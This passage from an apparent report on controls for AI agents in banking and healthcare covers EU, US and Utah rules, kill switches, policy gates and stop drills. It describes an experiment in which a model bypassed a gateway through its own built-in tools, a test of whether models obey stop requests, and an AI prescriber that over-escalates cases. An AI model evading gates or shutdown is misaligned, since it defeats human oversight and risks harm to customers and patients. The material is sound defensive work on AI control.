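A sepsis model would probably count as a medical device of this kind. The prescription agent is harder to classify. It may not be a medical device if it only checks that a renewal is due and forwards it, but it is more likely to be one if it judges whether the patient should keep taking the medicine.

The Act exempts some systems listed in Annex III if they do only a narrow or preparatory task, such as sorting documents. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate them, so credit scorers don't qualify.

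The Act's high-risk list isn't a reliable guide to which systems need a gate. The Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so it barely regulates the refund agent, even though that agent can lose a lot of money. In August 2025, the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, published an opinion on how existing insurance law applies to insurance uses of AI outside the high-risk list. It covers records, fairness, data and human oversight, in proportion to the risk.

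### Stopping, logging and documentation under the Act

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, ignore or reverse its output, and bring it to a halt in a safe state "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which even very experienced radiologists showed in the mammography experiment.

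A stop button that meets the wording of Article 14 may still be a weak kill switch. The article sets no time limit for stopping and doesn't require the button to be independent of the model. Suppose a bank finds a fault in its credit scorer and stops it, but 300 faulty scores are already waiting in the lending system. The lending system will still use those scores to refuse applicants. The bank needs a second control that makes the lending system reject any score produced since the fault began.

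Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. A gate's decision log can supply only part of this record, because a fault may arise inside the system before any request reaches the gate.

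Six months is a short time to keep payment logs. An EU customer can report an unauthorised payment up to 13 months after it left her account, and the bank may then want to know what its agent did. The refund agent makes about 864,000 refunds a month, so 13 months of entries at two kilobytes each would take up about 22 gigabytes, which costs little to store. The stronger reason to limit the log is the personal data in it, and the bank can store the customer's reference number instead of her name and complaint.

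Under Article 26, a bank that deploys the system must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. If the bank has reason to think using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay.

A lender therefore needs a procedure for responding to the fairness alarm. If the alarm reveals a real gap in approval rates between groups that are equally likely to repay, the bank may well have to stop using the score. It then needs someone with the authority to suspend the score at once, and a fallback, such as loan officers or an older score that it has tested for the same gap.

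The EU AI Act requires documentation as well as runtime controls. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must write technical documentation covering its design, data, tests, risk management and human oversight, and must keep it up to date. The provider must also give the deployer instructions for use. Lenders and insurers whose use of AI is on the Act's high-risk list must assess its effects on people's rights before they start using the system.

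A bank that builds a credit scorer for its own use is both provider and deployer, so it has both sets of duties. Most breaches of these duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

Most of the high-risk duties should have started in August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed both:

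| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models have to document them for companies that build on them |
| 2 August 2026 | Systems that deal directly with people have to make clear that they are AI, unless it is obvious |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the Annex III uses, including credit, life and health insurance, and emergency care |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in medical devices and other regulated products |

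The first two dates matter for the refund agent. The bank can ask for the underlying model's documentation, and customers who message the agent should know that it isn't a person.

A system put on the market before the high-risk duties take effect for its type generally has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore install a credit scorer in November 2027 and avoid many of these duties for years. Avoiding them would not be worthwhile if it discouraged the bank from correcting the scorer.

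In the meantime, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them, with some exceptions. When the exception is that the decision is necessary for a contract, they can still ask for a person to intervene. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. A lender therefore already needs people who can review an automated refusal, and they could also be part of its fallback.

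### What US banks were doing in November 2026

Some US banks have tightened their controls on AI agents without waiting for new rules. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reported on 23 November that several large and mid-sized banks were restricting their own agents because of the July break-in at Hugging Face. After the break-in, several banks set up internal teams to examine their systems. They had already been blocking other companies' agents from making transactions in customers' accounts.

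The reported measures are mostly about access. Banks are separating agents from critical systems, giving them fewer credentials, restricting what they can do and keeping test environments apart from daily operations. They are also including agents in the programmes that manage employees' access. One source said that banks were limiting how long agents can keep working, preventing agents from accessing passwords and records, and planning how to keep operating if they have to shut an agent down.

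These are sensible first measures, but an agent whose job is to make payments also needs limits on the size of each payment and the total paid. Reuters relied on unnamed sources and didn't count the banks, so its report is good evidence that some banks are acting, but not of how common or effective the measures are. One source also said the incident had discouraged banks from adopting the latest models.

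### Expectations by authority

| Authority and source | Force | Documents | Runtime limits or means of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank agencies, SR 26-2 | Guidance that excludes generative AI and agents | Tests, validation and governance of models | Monitoring of models |
| US bank agencies, safety and security standards | Binding | Written security programme | Suitable internal controls and access limits |
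| US states, bulletin on insurers' AI | Guidance on binding laws | Written AI programme | Oversight, with no specific switch |
| MAS, AI guidelines | Guidance, in phases from October 2027 | Oversight and risk management systems | Life-cycle controls by October 2028 |
| MAS, paper on runtime safeguards | Proposal | Records of agents' actions | Checks before each action |
| FSB, June 2026 draft | Voluntary practices | Records of AI uses and agents' transactions | Approval of large payments, minimum permissions and a kill switch |
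| PRA, SS1/23 | Guidance for certain banks | Model inventory and independent validation | Restrictions on using a model |
| UK operational resilience rules | Binding | List of important services and their tolerances | Ability to continue service within those tolerances |
| EU, DORA | Binding | Risk framework and register of suppliers | Access limits, alerts, connections that staff can cut at once, and continuity plans |
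| EU payment law | Binding | Written report if suspected fraud delays a refund | Authentication tied to amount and payee, and a deadline for refunds |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Technical documentation, instructions and logs | A stop function, human oversight and a duty to suspend dangerous use |

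## Meeting the expectations of healthcare regulators

Bank supervisors examine an institution and its controls, whereas the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates products, so a hospital first has to know whether its software is a medical device. If it is, the manufacturer generally answers to the FDA for the software's design, updates and faults. If it isn't, the hospital has to rely on state law, accreditation standards and professional duties, most of which assume that a person makes the decisions.

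### Which software is a medical device

In the United States, software meant for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease is a device unless an exemption applies. Congress created an exemption for some clinical decision support in 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency now reads it. The software must meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
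2. It works from medical information that clinicians ordinarily use, such as symptoms and test results.
3. It gives recommendations to a healthcare professional and doesn't direct or replace that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Software for urgent decisions usually fails the fourth condition because clinicians don't have time to review its reasons. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public briefing, gives the example of software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems. The FDA doesn't intend to regulate this software if it meets the other conditions, but the same software is a device if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours, and so is a sepsis alarm. A language model may qualify for the exemption if it lets the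 clinician check its reasons.

Under the January 2026 guidance, software that gives only one recommendation still fails the third condition, but the FDA will no longer enforce the device rules if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A manufacturer that relies on this policy is in a weaker position than one with a true exemption, because the FDA can change its enforcement policy without a change in the law.

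Many of the checks that a hospital would put in a policy gate are exempt. Innolitics' copy of the guidance, *2026 FDA Guidance*, lists warnings about drug interactions, allergies and duplicate prescriptions as exempt if they go to a professional who can review their basis. Software that advises patients directly is not exempt. A gate that flags a renewal and passes it to a pharmacist is therefore close to the FDA's examples, while one that refuses the renewal without telling anyone is further from them and could leave a patient without medicine.

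Software that the FDA doesn't regulate must still comply with other laws. State law governs who may prescribe, and a federal nondiscrimination rule requires most hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by the decision tools they use. The requirement that certified record software display source attributes ends on 28 December.

### What the FDA asks of an AI device

The FDA controls AI devices mostly by reviewing documents before the devices are sold. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. According to *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025), the draft covers risks, data and the user interface throughout a product's life. It suggests a model card for users and recommends a plan for monitoring performance after release.

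The FDA had not finalized its draft guidance when Chen (2026) reviewed it in May in *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance*. The final version is on the FDA's "B-list" of guidance it intends to publish if it has the resources. Manufacturers can use the draft to anticipate reviewers' questions, but neither draft nor final guidance is binding.

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get future updates authorised in advance. The FDA completed its guidance on these plans in December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance for AI-Enabled Device Software*. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, describe the August 2025 version, which also explains when a change still needs a new application. A plan sets out the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test each one,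 and their risks and benefits.

For example, the maker of a sepsis alarm might plan to retrain it on each hospital's patients. The plan could require every retrained version to catch at least 60% of cases in a test on recent patients before release. This requirement works like a gate on new versions, but it doesn't check individual alerts. Such a plan is also hard to follow for a manufacturer whose device depends on a general-purpose language model, because the model's provider may replace it with a version that nobody has tested against the plan.

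After release, the manufacturer has to handle complaints and report serious harm to the FDA. It generally has 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause one, and five working days if the problem needs urgent action to protect the public. These reports help the FDA find faults that appear in many hospitals, but they are far too slow to serve as a circuit breaker, since a hospital's prescription agent sending three renewals a minute for eight hours a day would send 43,200 in 30 days.

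### What a recall stops

A recall is the usual legal means of stopping the use of a faulty device, but it often leaves the device in use. Most recalls are voluntary, and a repair legally counts as a recall, as does a removal. For software, the repair is often an update, and the product stays in use while customers install it. A manufacturer that corrects or removes a device to reduce a health risk normally has ten working days to tell the FDA.

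The FDA can also order a company to stop distributing a device and to tell users to stop using it, if the device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death. The FDA rarely has to issue such an order, and when it does, people still have to shut the software off. Either the manufacturer disables it remotely, or hospital staff read the notice and switch it off.

In 2024 Tandem Diabetes Care recalled version 2.7 of an iPhone app for its insulin pumps. The app could crash and restart repeatedly, which drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down. The FDA had counted 224 injuries and no deaths by mid-April. The remedy was a new version of the app. Ordering every patient to stop using the pump would have done more harm, since a person with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill within hours of losing insulin.

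### Automated insulin delivery as a regulated gate

Insulin systems are the best example of runtime control under FDA rules. The FDA regulates the glucose sensor, the pump and the controller (the algorithm that sets the dose) as separate devices, so patients can combine products from different companies. Each type of device has its own binding conditions, called "special controls".

Control-IQ, Tandem's controller, was the first that the FDA authorised under this arrangement, in December 2019. It predicts the patient's glucose 30 minutes ahead and acts within fixed limits:

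| Situation | What Control-IQ does | Equivalent in an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted glucose above 180 mg/dL | Gives 60% of the calculated correction, at most once an hour | Limit on each action and on their frequency |
| Predicted glucose below 70 mg/dL | Suspends background insulin | Automatic stop for one kind of action |
| No sensor reading for 20 minutes | Returns to the patient's preset background rate | Fallback when a gate loses its facts |
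| Blocked tube, low battery or dangerous glucose | Sounds an alarm | Alert to a person who can act |

If the predicted glucose is 230 mg/dL, the target is 110 and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40, the full correction is (230 − 110) ÷ 40 = 3 units. If no earlier insulin is still acting, the controller gives 60% of that, or 1.8 units, and then waits an hour before giving another correction. Because of this wait, a faulty sensor that read far too high for an hour could cause one such correction instead of twelve, one for each five-minute reading, although the background insulin rate might also rise.

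The special controls don't specify the 60% or the one-hour wait. They require the manufacturer to identify the system's hazards, build measures to control them and show by testing that the measures work. An overdose is the most obvious hazard, so dose limits follow from this in practice. On some other points the rules are more explicit:

- Safe treatment must continue when the devices lose contact and when they reconnect. The rule for pumps mentions a return to a preset, safe rate as one way to do this.
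- The devices must verify each other's identity, so that an outsider can't send the pump a command.
- The controller must keep a record of its commands, alarms, faults and lost connections.

The law thus requires a fallback and something very like a decision log, and it lets the company that understands the product set the limits. Rules for other AI agents could follow the same approach. But insulin dosing is an unusually easy case, because blood glucose is the one number to control, a sensor measures it, and decades of evidence show how insulin changes it. A gate that checks whether a patient should stay on an antidepressant has nothing comparable to rely on.

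### What hospitals are expected to do

The FDA doesn't run hospitals, and much of their AI isn't a device. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, published joint guidance on using AI responsibly. It is voluntary and has seven elements:

- policies and a governance structure
- patient privacy and openness with patients
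- data security
- continuing monitoring of quality
- voluntary, confidential reporting of safety events
- assessment of risk and bias
- staff training

Of the seven elements, monitoring is the closest to a runtime control, and it would have helped the hospitals that kept using the first Epic sepsis model for years. None of the elements provides a way to stop the software. A hospital that takes monitoring seriously still needs one, because otherwise staff who discover that a model no longer works can only report it.

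The guidance could become a requirement for accreditation, which hospitals depend on for Medicare payments. For now, a hospital that ignores it breaks no rule. The hospital probably faces more risk in court, where a patient's lawyer could ask why it had not followed its own accreditor's advice.

### Laws against automatic denials

State legislatures have been stricter with health insurers. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids insurers to let AI deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or other qualified professional must make those decisions, considering the patient's own history and circumstances. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas have passed laws with similar aims. Insurers may still let AI approve requests by itself, which makes sense because a wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can leave a patient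 untreated.

The rule that only a licensed clinician may deny, reduce or delay care is one of the few in healthcare that a policy gate can enforce almost word for word. The gate lets approvals through and holds any denial or reduction, such as 10 days of treatment when the doctor asked for 20, until the claims system has a decision from a named, licensed clinician. The gate also has to set a deadline for that decision, because leaving a request in a queue indefinitely delays care.

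A gate can't verify that a clinician thought about the case. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A gate that checked only for a doctor's signature would have passed all of those denials. Cigna disputed the account.

An insurer can make its gate harder to satisfy by recording how long the clinician had the file open and sending very quick denials to a second reviewer. It should also measure how often clinicians disagree with the AI.

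### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has gone furthest in letting software prescribe. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend enforcement of particular rules for a company that agrees to a controlled trial. In October 2025 it signed such an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for Utah residents, and the pilot started in January 2026. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

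Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the AI to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI may not start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances, such as opioids. It can renew only drugs on an approved list. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* puts the number of drugs on the list at 191, while *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), by Michelle Mello of Stanford, puts it at 192. Doctronic left out all injectable drugs for safety.

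The list still ranges from vitamins and allergy tablets to the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide, which has a narrow margin between a useful and a dangerous dose. It groups drugs by the condition they treat rather than by the harm a wrong renewal could do, and all of them go through the same three phases of review. Ranking them by risk would have let the state end doctors' review of vitamin renewals early and continue it longer for blood thinners.

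A renewal goes through these steps:

1. The patient proves her identity through an outside verification company.
2. She photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI reads it and matches the name to her identity.
3. Doctronic looks up her latest prescription in Surescripts, a national prescription network. If the dose or schedule has changed, the case goes to a doctor.
4. The AI asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
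5. It applies clinical guidelines, and either recommends the renewal or escalates the case.
6. The pharmacy receives the renewal with a label saying that it came from an AI. The pharmacist can refer it to a doctor.

The third step is good gate design because the dose comes from an independent record as well as a photograph, which a patient could alter. The fourth step is weaker because many of the answers come from the patient, who may forget a medicine or not know that a kidney test was abnormal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to require access to the patient's health record, and compares the benefits of access with the information that US clinicians normally have when they renew a prescription. That is a fair standard for deciding whether the AI is worse than current practice, but not for deciding how safe it could be.

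#### Three phases of review

For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor checks every renewal afterwards. After that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare reports that the second phase will check only a 10% sample, but the agreement requires review of every case, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) also describes clinician review soon after each prescription. The office can amend the plan in writing, but cutting review to 10% would remove most of the protection that the second phase offers.

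A person acts as a gate only in the first phase. In the third phase, the 10% sample has a 10% chance of including a given dangerous renewal and a 41% chance of including at least one of five (1 − 0.9⁵). The doctor may also see a sampled renewal weeks after the patient has taken the drug. A second language model is meant to review every conversation, which would catch some errors sooner, but it is a guardrail model and can miss the same errors as the first.

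#### Results so far

The state published results for the first five months in May. Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewal in 72 and escalated 28. Doctors' reviews came out roughly like this:

| AI's decision | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (72) | 65 or 66 | 6 or 7 needed more information |
| Escalate (28) | 19 | 9 were overly cautious |

A second doctor then reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. If a renewal counts as appropriate when either doctor accepted it, agreement rises from 91% to 97%, leaving about two doubtful renewals per 100 requests. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state as saying that overcaution in a new system is "appropriate and welcome".

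These figures are encouraging, but the sample is small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. They were also checking a recommendation the AI had already made, using facts it had gathered, so automation bias may have raised their agreement with it. The state has started an independent review. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. An outside team had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit, and the office relies on policy gates, which it calls "hard stops", to keep the AI from dispensing controlled substances. Such gates are the right defense against users who can manipulate a model. The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months.

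#### Who can stop it

The office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. Doctronic would then lose its protection from the state's rules on unlicensed practice, so it would have a strong motive to switch the AI off immediately. If the company fails to meet its obligations, the office can demand a corrective plan and cancel the agreement if the plan is inadequate. Doctronic must report monthly on approvals, refusals and the AI's agreement with doctors. It must also report any harm it learns of, but the agreement sets no deadline for doing so outside the monthly cycle.

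This is a legal kill switch, and the agreement doesn't require a technical one. It sets no deadline for stopping and doesn't specify what should happen to renewals that the pharmacy hasn't filled. It names the measures for moving between phases, such as the rate of agreement with doctors, but sets no threshold for any of them.

On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state that it had learned of the pilot agreement only after it was made, and 11 of its 14 members asked for the pilot to be suspended immediately. The Department of Commerce refused the next day, saying that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That reason was reasonable for the first phase but will no longer hold in the third. The American College of Physicians opposes any move to autonomous renewals without independent evidence that they are safe and effective.

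The agreement preserves a patient's right to sue, but Mello finds it unclear how far Doctronic would be accountable for an error, according to TechTarget. She also warns of "scope creep", in which a company changes an accepted tool with less scrutiny than the tool first received. Doctronic already hopes to add injectable diabetes drugs.

#### A newer pilot with numerical conditions

*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October Utah had four pilots, run by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems had signed on. Unlike Doctronic's AI, Nolla's can issue a first prescription, for acne. According to Nolla's account in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two doctors independently approve each of the first 100 patients' prescriptions, and the company needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious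 adverse events and written permission from the state to move to the next stage.

Numbers like these make it harder to dispute the result afterwards, but they need exact definitions. Doctronic would fail a 95% test if only the first doctor's opinion counted, but pass if either doctor's approval were enough. Finding no serious events in 100 patients is also weak evidence, because it rules out only rates above about 3%.

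### Britain and the European Union

In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software as a device if it has a medical purpose. Manufacturers of lower-risk software can still declare compliance themselves, so buyers get less outside checking than in the EU. Since June 2025, stricter rules on post-market surveillance have required manufacturers to collect performance data on their devices and to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. The MHRA can suspend the supply of a dangerous device or require its recall. It also runs AI Airlock, a programme for testing AI devices under supervision, and in September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. None of these measures sets a specific runtime limit for AI agents.

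Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, an outside body must assess most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Systems that measure a patient and adjust treatment themselves, including automated insulin delivery, are in the highest risk class. The regulation also requires some runtime controls. A device that delivers drugs must be able to prevent or signal a dangerous error in the amount, and must guard against the accidental release of a dangerous dose. A device that monitors a patient must sound an alarm when the patient could die or seriously deteriorate. These requirements suit pumps and bedside monitors, but software that only sends an order to a pharmacy doesn't deliver anything itself. From August 2028, the AI Act's requirement for a stop function will apply to AI devices that need outside assessment.

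### Does any health regulator require a kill switch?

No major health regulator appears to require an AI kill switch by that name, but similar requirements exist for other medical technology. US radiation rules require a CT scanner to let its operator stop the X-ray exposure at any point in a scan longer than half a second, and to stop it automatically after certain faults. Regulators wrote such rules for machines whose danger they understood well, and they haven't yet written similar ones for software that prescribes.

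| Rule | Force | Documents | Runtime limit or means of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on decision support | Guidance | Explanation of each recommendation's basis | None, but relies on a clinician to decide |
| FDA draft on AI devices | Draft guidance | Suggested model card, test results and monitoring plan | None specified |
| Change control plan | Binding on a manufacturer that uses one | Planned changes, tests and risks | Blocks untested versions, not actions |
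| FDA special controls for insulin systems | Binding | Evidence from tests | Hazard controls, safe treatment after lost contact, and a log |
| US recall rules | Binding | Reports and notices | A legal order that people must carry out |
| Joint Commission and CHAI | Voluntary | Policies, assessments and training records | Monitoring, with no stop |
| California's SB 1120 | Binding on insurers | Written review procedures | No denial without a clinician |
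| Utah's agreement with Doctronic | Binding contract | Monthly reports | Drug list, escalation, and cancellation by the state |
| UK device rules | Binding | Technical file and surveillance data | Suspension of supply or recall |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding | Technical file and surveillance data | Dose protection and alarms for some devices |

Binding limits apply to devices that act on the body, which is fairly sensible, but they leave a gap for software that acts through other people's systems. A wrong medication order can hurt a patient as badly as a faulty pump, and a busy pharmacist may be the only check between the agent and the patient.

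### What this means for the prescription agent

The hospital's legal position depends on how much the agent decides. If it only checks dates and forwards renewals that a doctor has already authorised, it is close to administrative software, which US law exempts from the device rules. If it assesses whether the patient should continue the medication and recommends an answer to a pharmacist or doctor, it may qualify as exempt decision support or benefit from the FDA's enforcement policy. If it makes that assessment and sends the order itself, no professional reviews the recommendation, so the decision-support exemption doesn't apply. The hospital would also need permission like the one Utah gave Doctronic.

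The second arrangement is the best place to start. Reviewing three renewals a minute, at two minutes each, would keep six pharmacists busy all day, so the hospital will soon want to let some renewals through unreviewed. It should decide this drug by drug, and only once it has enough evidence. If the first 250 renewals contain no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, or 17 serious errors among the 1,440 renewals the agent sends in a day. To rule out more than one a day, the hospital needs about 4,320 renewals without a serious error. It can collect these in three days if someone actually checks each renewal. Blood thinners need their own count, because thousands of correct skin cream renewals don't show that the agent handles blood thinners safely.

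The hospital's gate can borrow much of Utah's design and improve on it, since the hospital holds the patient's record:

| What the gate finds | Result |
|---|---|
| Controlled substance, or drug not on the approved list | Block and send to a doctor |
| Dose differs from the latest prescription | Hold for a pharmacist |
| New allergy, interaction or abnormal test in the record | Hold for a pharmacist |
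| Required blood test missing or out of date | Hold for a pharmacist, who can authorise a short supply |
| Too many renewals since the last appointment | Send to a doctor |
| Record or prescription network unavailable | Send to a pharmacist |

The short supply serves the same purpose as the insulin pump's preset rate. Giving a patient a week of a familiar medicine while someone arranges a blood test is usually safer than giving 90 days or none. A pharmacist has to make this decision, because a few drugs should be stopped when the test is missing.

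No regulator will supply the kill switch, so the hospital has to set its own conditions for using it. It might disable the tool that sends orders after one serious error, after any order for a controlled substance gets past the gate, or when pharmacists' agreement with the agent falls below 95% over the latest 500 reviews. Any pharmacist should be able to use the switch. If the hospital buys the agent, the contract should also require the supplier to report a dangerous fault within hours, because the legal deadlines for device reports are days or weeks and may not apply to the agent at all.

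## Testing the controls and proving that they work

A hospital that sets its own conditions for using a kill switch also has to test whether the switch works. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) separates four levels of confidence in a control: it exists, someone has reviewed its design, tests have measured its effect, and an independent team has verified those tests. Nobody has validated the scheme, but the difference between a reviewed design and a measured effect matters in practice. Knight Capital, for example, had a $2 million position limit that couldn't stop any orders.

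Before running a stop drill, testers look for routes by which refunds can reach the payment system that the switch doesn't cover, because the drill proves little if such a route exists.

### Look for ways around the gate

The bank should list every credential, program and network connection that could trigger a payment, including old keys, test systems with live connections and any tools that came with the agent's software. It should then try to send a $1 refund to one of its own accounts through each. Every attempt that doesn't go through the gate should fail.

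An agent's built-in tools are easy to overlook. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) connected a gateway to two programs that run agents and left the programs' own command-line, file and web tools switched on. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action and never called the gateway.

Such attempts cover only the routes that somebody thought of, so the bank should also match the payment system's records against the decision log, as it would for a safety case. It should check in both directions, because a refund that was allowed in the log but never appears in the payment system may be a failed payment or a false log entry.

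### Replay past actions against a new rule

Before enforcing a new rule, the bank can run it over old requests. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, work out what such a replay can establish. They follow each recorded task up to the point where the old and new rules first differ, which leaves three possibilities:

- The rules never differ, so the recorded outcome stands.
- The new rule ends the task, so its outcome is whatever harm had already happened plus the cost of stopping.
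- The new rule refuses one action and the agent carries on. The log can't show what it would have done next.

Suppose the bank wants to require a clerk's approval for refunds above $300 instead of $500. It can use last month's log to count how many more requests the clerks would have received, but not to determine whether the agent would have split a $450 refund into two of $225 after a refusal.

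Zhao and colleagues tested this on an agent that types commands into an isolated computer. A log of 7,200 tasks wasn't enough to decide whether to adopt either of two gates that let the agent try again after a refusal. They restored the saved state of the tasks that each gate would have interrupted and ran only the rest of those tasks. This led to the same decisions as live tests, with half as many calls to the agent.

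The log also has to record when harm occurred. If it shows only that a task ended badly, nobody can tell whether a stop at step three would have come in time. Without the timing, the highest harm rate that Zhao and colleagues couldn't rule out rose by up to 2.5 times. Their method also assumes that nothing else changes, so it fails if the bank tells the agent about the new limit and the agent adapts.

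The bank should next run the rule on live requests in log-only mode. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a counter of requests whose outcome the new rule would have changed. If the count stays at zero, the rule wouldn't block current traffic, but that could be because the rule contains a misspelled tool name. To check, the bank should send a few requests that the rule ought to block.

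### Break the gate on purpose

Staff should disable the gate's rules, purchase records and guardrail model one at a time in a copy of the live system, and check whether each action is handled as the bank chose. They should test the kill switch the same way. Hemingway's sample code would fail that test because the agent keeps running when the stop flag is missing.

A slow component can be more dangerous than one that has failed completely. If looking up the purchase records takes 30 seconds, the gate may time out and allow the refund, even though it correctly blocks refunds when the records are completely unavailable. Srivastava also recommends testing under heavy load, during partial outages and while the monitoring is down.

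Two controls need to be tested together before anyone relies on the combination. Suppose that, in tests with deliberately introduced faults, the gate misses 10% of excessive refunds and the payment system's own limit misses 20%. If the failures were independent, 2% of excessive refunds would get past both controls. Without evidence that the failures are independent, the figure could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. The bank's two checks both use the purchase price, so one wrong price could defeat both.

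### Run stop drills under load

The bank should run these drills at twice its busiest minute, or 60 refunds a minute, on a copy of the system with a test payment service. The organiser starts a stream of faulty refunds without telling the manager on duty when it will begin. A drill might go like this:

| Event | Time since the first faulty refund |
|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 6 min 0 s |
| Manager presses the switch | 9 min 0 s |
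| Screen shows "stopped" | 9 min 20 s |
| Last faulty refund takes effect | 11 min 40 s |

The time to stop is 11 minutes 40 seconds. If staff had used the time on the screen, they would have missed 2 minutes 20 seconds of payments from a queue. At the faulty agent's rate of $17,000 a minute, those payments would be worth about $40,000.

The agent in the drill shouldn't cooperate, so a simple program that keeps sending refund requests whatever it receives can take the model's place. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts a stop request into recorded tasks and measures whether the model complies. A good result on this test is welcome, but it doesn't show that the kill switch works.

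A few drills should use the live system, because a copy may lack an old connection or have faster links. The bank can limit the risk by using its own test accounts and disabling only one tool.

### Rehearse the fallback

A rehearsal continues after the stop drill and covers the outage and the recovery. If the bank turns off the refund agent for 30 minutes while 20 refund requests arrive each minute, 600 build up. When the agent restarts, it processes 22 a minute, but 20 new ones still arrive each minute, so it needs five hours to clear the backlog. The bank should also have clerks handle urgent complaints during the half hour without using the agent's notes.

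The people who approve held actions need testing too. Srivastava would count human review as a control only after measuring it with planted errors at a realistic workload. The bank could mix 20 improper refunds into a week's normal queue and count how many the clerks catch. An announced test on a quiet afternoon would probably overstate how many they catch.

### Repeat the tests after a change

Trading law requires reviews at least once a year, but an agent's model, tools and rules may change every month. Repeating every test after every change would be safest, though a bank that finds this too expensive may end up skipping tests at random. Srivastava suggests recording what each piece of evidence depends on and using a table like this:

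| Importance of the changed part to the evidence | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Evidence no longer valid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

A new model invalidates the bank's figures for how often the agent proposes improper refunds, but it has little effect on a test of whether the gate compares two amounts correctly. If the bank adds a tool, however small it seems, it needs to search again for ways around the gate.

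These settings are illustrative, and Srivastava acknowledges that they don't account for many small patches adding up. So the bank should also repeat the whole plan at fixed intervals, perhaps every quarter. A short set of tests, including one request that the gate must block and one that it must allow, can run automatically after every change.

### Five measures

Published experiments with gates used other organisations' rules and tasks, so the bank has to measure its own:

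| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Agent's refunds with a matching decision to allow them ÷ all its refunds in the payment system | 864,000 ÷ 864,012 = 99.9986% |
| Missed violations | Planted violations that the gate allowed ÷ all planted violations | 3 ÷ 200 = 1.5% |
| Wrongful blocks | Proper requests that the gate blocked ÷ all proper requests | 288 ÷ 28,800 = 1% |
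| Time to stop | First harmful action to the last one that takes effect | 11 min 40 s |
| Time to restore | Stop until customers again wait no longer than usual | 5 h 30 min |

Even with 99.9986% coverage, 12 refunds bypassed the gate. Staff should trace each one, because a thief who finds an open route can use it again.

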